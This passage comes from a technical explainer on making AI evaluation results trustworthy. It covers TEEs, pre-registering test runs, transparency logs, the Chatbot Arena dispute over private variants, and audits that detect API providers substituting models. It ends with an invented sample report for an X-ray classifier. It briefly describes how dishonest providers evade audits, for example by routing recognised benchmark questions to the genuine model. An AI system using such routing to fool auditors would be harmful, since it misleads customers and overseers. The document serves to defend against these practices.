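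Alternatively, the developer could keep the weights, prove the model's answers and leave only the tools, the environment and the grader to the TEE. Someone who broke the TEE could fake tool results or grades but couldn't steal the weights. To prevent the developer from proving one conversation and having another graded, the TEE's signed record would have to include a hash of every message to and from the model, and the proofs would have to refer to the same hashes.

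If both the TEE and the proof cover the model's run, they must use the same whole-number version of the model. If the TEE ran the original version instead, about one token in seven could differ from the tokens in the proof, and an honest developer would fail the check.

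## Publishing every result and linking it to the model in service

A zero-knowledge proof or a signed record from a TEE covers a single run, so a developer can still make 27 runs and publish only the best.

### What the best of 27 gains by luck

Imagine *N* classifiers that all have a true accuracy of 94%. The developer tests each on its own random 1,000 images, so each score has a standard error of 0.75 points. Let *x* be a score's distance from 94%, counted in standard errors. One score falls below *x* with probability Φ(*x*), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The best score falls below *x* only if all of them do, which has probability Φ(*x*)^*N*. Setting this to one half gives the median. For *N* = 27, Φ(*x*) must be 0.5^(1/27) = 0.975, so *x* = 1.95. The average is slightly higher:

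E[best] = ∫ *x* · *N* · Φ(*x*)^(*N*−1) · φ(*x*) d*x*

where φ is the normal density. The integral is 1.54 for *N* = 10 and 2.00 for *N* = 27. The best of ten equal classifiers therefore gains about 1.2 points by luck, and the best of 27 about 1.5, so a 94% model would appear on the marketplace with 95.5%.

If all the classifiers share one test set, the gain is smaller, because hard images lower all the scores together. Suppose that for any two classifiers, exactly one is right on 40 of the 1,000 images. The difference between their scores then has a standard deviation of √40 = 6.3 images. Each classifier contributes a standard deviation of 6.3 / √2 = 4.5 images, so the best of 27 gains 2.0 × 4.5 = 9 images, or 0.9 points.

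In practice, some variants really are better. Suppose the true accuracies also vary, with a standard deviation of 0.75 points. Scores on separate test sets then have a standard deviation of √(0.75² + 0.75²) = 1.06 points, and the best of 27 is about 2.1 points above average. On average, half of that lead is a real difference in accuracy, and the other half is luck that would disappear if the winner were tested again on fresh images.

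### The dispute over Chatbot Arena

Developers could test several versions of a model privately on Chatbot Arena and publish only the score of the one they preferred. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) analysed two million battles (votes between two models' answers) involving 243 models from 42 providers. To count private variants, they also collected about 5,800 battles between January and March 2025. They attributed 27 anonymous models to Meta, which tested them before releasing Llama 4, ten to Google, seven to Amazon and none to academic labs. Meta had 16 more on a separate leaderboard for vision models. Several of the researchers disclose that they work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

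On Chatbot Arena's scale, a lead of 100 points corresponds to winning about 64% of votes. The paper reports its simulation results inconsistently. Its summary of findings gives a gain of about 100 points from testing ten variants, while the main text gives about 50 points from testing 20. The researchers also submitted two identical copies of a model to the real leaderboard without telling the operators. The copies scored 1069 and 1052, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them.

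LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* argues that the gap between the identical copies is ordinary noise because their confidence intervals overlap. The gap is noise, but a developer who is allowed to discard the lower score benefits from it. LMArena's objection to the simulation is stronger, because the original plot drew scores from normal distributions whose spread the researchers had chosen, and that spread determined the result. A technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, adds that the plot mixed luck with real differences between variants, and that helping developers find their best model is part of a benchmark's purpose.

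LMArena estimates that luck adds about 11 points to the best score after testing 50 variants with 3,000 votes. A rough calculation gives a similar figure. A score from *n* votes between evenly matched models has a standard error of about 347/√*n* points, or 6.3 points for 3,000 votes. The best of 50 equally good variants scores an average of 2.25 standard errors above the mean, or 14 points. The best of 27 scores about 13 points above the mean, which is equivalent to winning 52% of votes. Meta's total gain is unknown because the scores of its private variants aren't public.

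Private tests also give developers data they can use for training. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a related test, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena objects that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed prompts and uses a language model as the judge, so the result may not carry over to human votes.

The leaderboard has since changed its rules. Under its policy as of April 30, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), Arena labels a privately tested model's score "preliminary" until enough new votes arrive after the release. If the final score still includes the votes from private testing, an equal number of new ones removes only half of the effect of luck. Arena now also publishes a list of retired models. Singh and colleagues had found that 205 models were no longer active but only 47 were officially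 listed as retired. Arena still sends private results only to the developer, who can withdraw a variant during testing, and it sets no fixed limit on the number of variants. Singh and colleagues had recommended publishing every score and allowing perhaps three private variants at a time.

### Registering a test before running it

A marketplace for X-ray classifiers has no stream of fresh votes to correct a lucky score. It can test the winner on new images, or it can require a record of every attempt:

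1. *Register the plan.* Before the run, the developer and the tester publish the hash of the evaluation specification, the commitment to the weights, the root of the test set, the number of planned runs and a due date for the result.
2. *Number the runs.* The platform starts a test only if it has a number in the register.
3. *Log every run.* Each entry contains the start time, the score and a commitment to the outputs.
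4. *Publish failures and withdrawals.* If a run crashes or the developer stops it, the entry gives the reason and says who had already seen any results. A run with no result by the due date appears as missing.
5. *Sign the result.* The tester and the platform sign the score together with the number of runs this developer has registered on the same test set.

A hospital that sees 27 entries can account for their number by widening each confidence interval. To be 95% confident that all 27 intervals contain the true accuracies, it must extend each one 3.1 standard errors either side instead of 1.96, which increases the margin from ±1.5 points to ±2.3.

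Registration works best with secret test images, because a developer who has the images can try 27 models privately and register only the one that scores highest. When the images are secret, the developer can still compare models on other images, but luck on those doesn't carry over to the test. The platform also has to check who is registering, because a developer with three company names could divide its runs among them.

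The entries are easier to compare if they share a format, such as Every Eval Ever, which the EvalEval Coalition launched in February 2026. One record in the coalition's *Every Eval Ever Datastore* shows that the language model Grok 2 scored 3.8% when Arcadia Impact, a third party, tested it on GAIA, a test for AI assistants. A register could log the hash of such a record and keep the full file elsewhere.

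### How a transparency log exposes a deleted entry

Whoever runs the register could delete an embarrassing result. A transparency log makes this detectable with a hash tree like the one that fixes a test set. Suppose the log contains four entries with the hashes *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, and *b* belongs to a failed run. The operator signs and publishes the root:

R₄ = H(H(*a*, *b*), H(*c*, *d*))

When two more entries arrive, with the hashes *e* and *f*, the new root is R₆ = H(R₄, H(*e*, *f*)). A hospital that saved R₄ asks for H(*e*, *f*) and uses the two values to recompute R₆, which confirms that the first four entries are unchanged. If the operator had deleted *b*, the new tree would no longer contain R₄, and the operator could not find a value that hashes with R₄ to give the new root. With a million entries, the check takes only about twenty hashes.

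This works only if someone has saved the old root. An operator could also show the hospital one log and everyone else another. Readers can detect this by comparing roots, or prevent it by accepting only roots that several independent organisations have signed. A developer or tester who submits an entry should get a signed receipt as evidence in case the entry never appears.

A log can't show runs that nobody entered, such as tests on the developer's own computers. It can also contain false entries, so each score still needs to be backed by a proof, a trustworthy tester or a signed record from a TEE.

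### When the model in service changes

Meta's Llama 4 Maverick reached second place on Chatbot Arena, but users wondered why it seemed worse than models ranked below it. According to the news report *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*, Meta may have entered a version tuned for conversation rather than the one available to users. Arena now requires written confirmation that any model it lists before public release is identical to the released version, and it removes the score if the two differ.

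A provider can also change a model after the test. *Silent Updates* (2026) warns that customers may then receive a different model from the one described in compliance documents. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) monitored 189 endpoints from ten providers every hour for over four months and found 37 suspected changes on 29 of the endpoints. It tracked the probabilities that each model gave to a single token, which some APIs disclose.

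*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes a way to detect changes in a model using only the text of its replies. The method looks for prompts on which two possible next tokens have nearly equal scores. At a very low temperature, a tiny change in the weights then has a large effect on each token's chance of being chosen. If two tokens have equal scores, each has a 50% chance. If one score rises by 0.01 at a temperature of 0.01, that token's chance becomes 1 / (1 + e^(−1)) = 73%. The method costs about a thirtieth as much as alternatives, and the study ran it on 131 endpoints. Such monitoring detects changes, but not whether the model got worse.

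Resellers can also substitute a different model for the one they advertise. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, identified 17 unofficial services that resell access to well-known models, and 187 research papers that used them. They tested 24 endpoints at three of the services, and 11 failed a check of the model's identity. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 83.8% of questions correctly on MedQA, a medical test, through the official API but only about 37% through the resellers, so their customers could not have relied on the official score. The three services aren't a random sample, so the failure rate may not apply to the other 14.

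### Auditing an API from its replies

Statistical audits compare an API's replies with those of a trusted copy of the model. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) send the same prompts to both and count the positions at which two replies agree. If the API serves the right model, its replies should agree with the reference replies as often as the reference replies agree with each other. The auditor shuffles replies between the two sets many times to see how large a gap can arise by chance. They found that 11 of 31 commercial endpoints for Llama models differed from Meta's published weights.

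*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that asks the API each question only once. The auditor generates 100 replies to the same question with the public weights and ranks the API's reply among them by how unusual its words are. Every rank is equally likely if the API is running the right model, but the ranks tend to cluster if it is running a substitute.

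A provider that sends only some requests to a cheaper model is harder to catch. Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, look for individual replies that the claimed model would be very unlikely to write. They compute

*z* = (surprise of the reply − expected surprise) / standard deviation

where a token's surprise is −log of its probability under the claimed model. Honest providers use different temperatures, so the auditor first finds the temperature that brings the *z* values of the whole batch as close as possible to zero on balance. The audit then raises an alarm if more than five to eight of 200 replies, depending on the test conditions, have a *z* above 3. The auditor sets this limit by trying 16 to 19 legitimate configurations of the genuine model.

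These last two methods require public weights. For closed models, an auditor can compare a reseller's outputs with those of the developer's official API. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) repeatedly asks models to pick a letter, number or colour, because models differ in which answers they give most often. *AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) instead records which of several equivalent tools a model chooses, such as one of three calendar programs.

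| Audit | Requests to the API | Detection | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | About 250 | Median of 77% for altered versions of a model | Little power against 16-bit versions |
| Zhu and colleagues | 100 | 39% to 64% for 4-bit versions, averaged over all shares of substituted replies | Only 5% to 13% for 8-bit versions |
| Mei and colleagues | 200 | At least 69% in 13 of 16 settings, with 10% of replies substituted | Almost never caught one deployment of the previous release when replies were long |
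| Miao and colleagues | 250 | High for complete substitution among 16 models | Changed settings can cause an alarm |
| Wang and colleagues | 1,000 | All 630 pairs of different models | Missed substitution once 40% to 50% of replies were genuine |

The detection rates aren't directly comparable. Mei and colleagues required each method to tolerate every configuration they treated as legitimate, and under that requirement, adapted versions of the tests by Gao and by Zhu detected none of the 10% substitutions. An auditor who doesn't know a provider's settings has to accept either more false alarms or a lower chance of detecting a substitution.

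Hidden instructions are a common cause of false alarms. Wang and colleagues added harmless system prompts to five unchanged models, making 15 cases in all. Gao's test wrongly rejected ten of them, Zhu's rejected eight and their own rejected one. Adding a single space made Gao's test reject three of the five models. Some of the 11 Llama endpoints may therefore have served the right weights with unusual settings. Repeating an audit also makes false alarms more likely. A weekly audit with a 5% false-alarm rate has a 93% chance of flagging an honest provider at least once a year. An alarm should therefore lead to a second test with new prompts before anyone accuses the provider.

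Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, describe how dishonest providers can evade audits. A provider that recognises a well-known benchmark question can send it to the genuine model and everything else to a cheaper one. Asking a model for its name doesn't help, because a hidden instruction can change the answer. Reduced precision is especially hard to detect. Programs trained to tell 8-bit versions from the originals by their writing did no better than chance. Lower precision may barely change the score. The 8-bit version of Llama 3 70B scored 77.8% on MMLU, against 78.2% for the original. But the smaller 8B model's score on a mathematics test fell from 20.4% to 15.2%, so a buyer can't assume that lower precision is harmless.

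The hospital's classifier is closed, and its developer runs the only official API, so the hospital has no independent copy to compare it with. During the original test, the tester can run 360 extra images in the TEE and give the hospital those images and their outputs in confidence. Each month, the hospital sends 30 of them to the live service among its ordinary requests and compares the answers with the recorded outputs. The classifier returns a number with several decimals, which a different model would rarely reproduce. If a substitute handles a tenth of the requests, the chance that it receives none of the 30 images is 0.9^30, or about 4%. The hospital should use each image only once, because the developer could store it and return the original answer next time. A signed TEE record or a zero-knowledge proof with every reply would give stronger evidence, as in the systems by Schnabl et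 al. and South et al.

### A sample report for the X-ray classifier

The report below is invented, and its hashes are shortened. It describes a test run on secret images inside a TEE, which a hospital could check months later.

| Line | Entry | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Parties | Developer: Company A. Tester: Institute B, paid by the marketplace. Platform: Company C, which sells no medical software | Look up who owns and pays them |
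| 2. Registration | Log entry 4102, November 2, 2026, 09:00. One run planned, result due November 10 | Check the entry against a saved root of the log |
| 3. Model | Version 3.1, commitment 8c41… | Compare with the commitment in entry 4102 |
| 4. Test pool | 5,000 images, root 5be0…, logged on October 20 | Check the date, and read the auditor's report on a sample of labels |
| 5. Specification | Hash e27d…, full text attached. Threshold 0.62, chosen on other images | Hash the attached text and compare it with entry 4102 |
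| 6. Draw | 1,000 images, chosen with the public random number of November 3, 12:00 | Recompute the seed from lines 3 and 4 and the random number, then the list of images |
| 7. Outputs | 80 true positives, 20 false negatives, 40 false positives, 860 true negatives | Add them up: 1,000 images, 100 of them diseased |
| 8. Metrics | Accuracy 94.0%, precision 66.7%, recall 80.0%, positive-class F1 0.727 | Recompute from line 7 |
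| 9. Uncertainty (95%) | Accuracy 92.5% to 95.5%, recall 72% to 88%, F1 0.66 to 0.79. One image per patient | Recompute from line 7, and ask the auditor about repeat patients |
| 10. Evidence | TEE record covering lines 3 to 7 | Check the chip's signature, the manufacturer's certificates and the measurement of the public test code |
| 11. Other runs | Version 3.0: 92.8% accuracy (entry 3877). Version 3.1, first attempt: power failure before any result left the TEE (entry 4110) | Search the log for all entries by Company A |
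| 12. Patients | Adults from four hospitals, 10% diseased, three makes of X-ray machine | Compare with the hospital's own patients and machines |
| 13. Access | The developer has received no images or labels. This pool has supplied two draws | Read the tester's access ledger |
| 14. Live service | 360 reference images, 30 for each month | Send them to the service and compare the outputs |
| 15. Publication | Log entry 4131, November 4, signed by the tester, the platform and two outside witnesses of the log | Check the signatures, and recompute the root from the entry and the supplied hashes |

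The hospital can check lines 7 to 9 with a calculator, and free software could check the hashes and signatures in seconds. Line 11 shows that 94.0% is the better of two completed results. If versions 3.0 and 3.1 were equally good, the better score would be about 0.4 points above their true accuracy through luck alone. If the monthly check under line 14 returns different numbers, the hospital should ask for an explanation and repeat the check with unused images. If the developer admits to installing version 3.2, the 94.0% no longer applies to the product, and the new version needs its own registration, draw and report.
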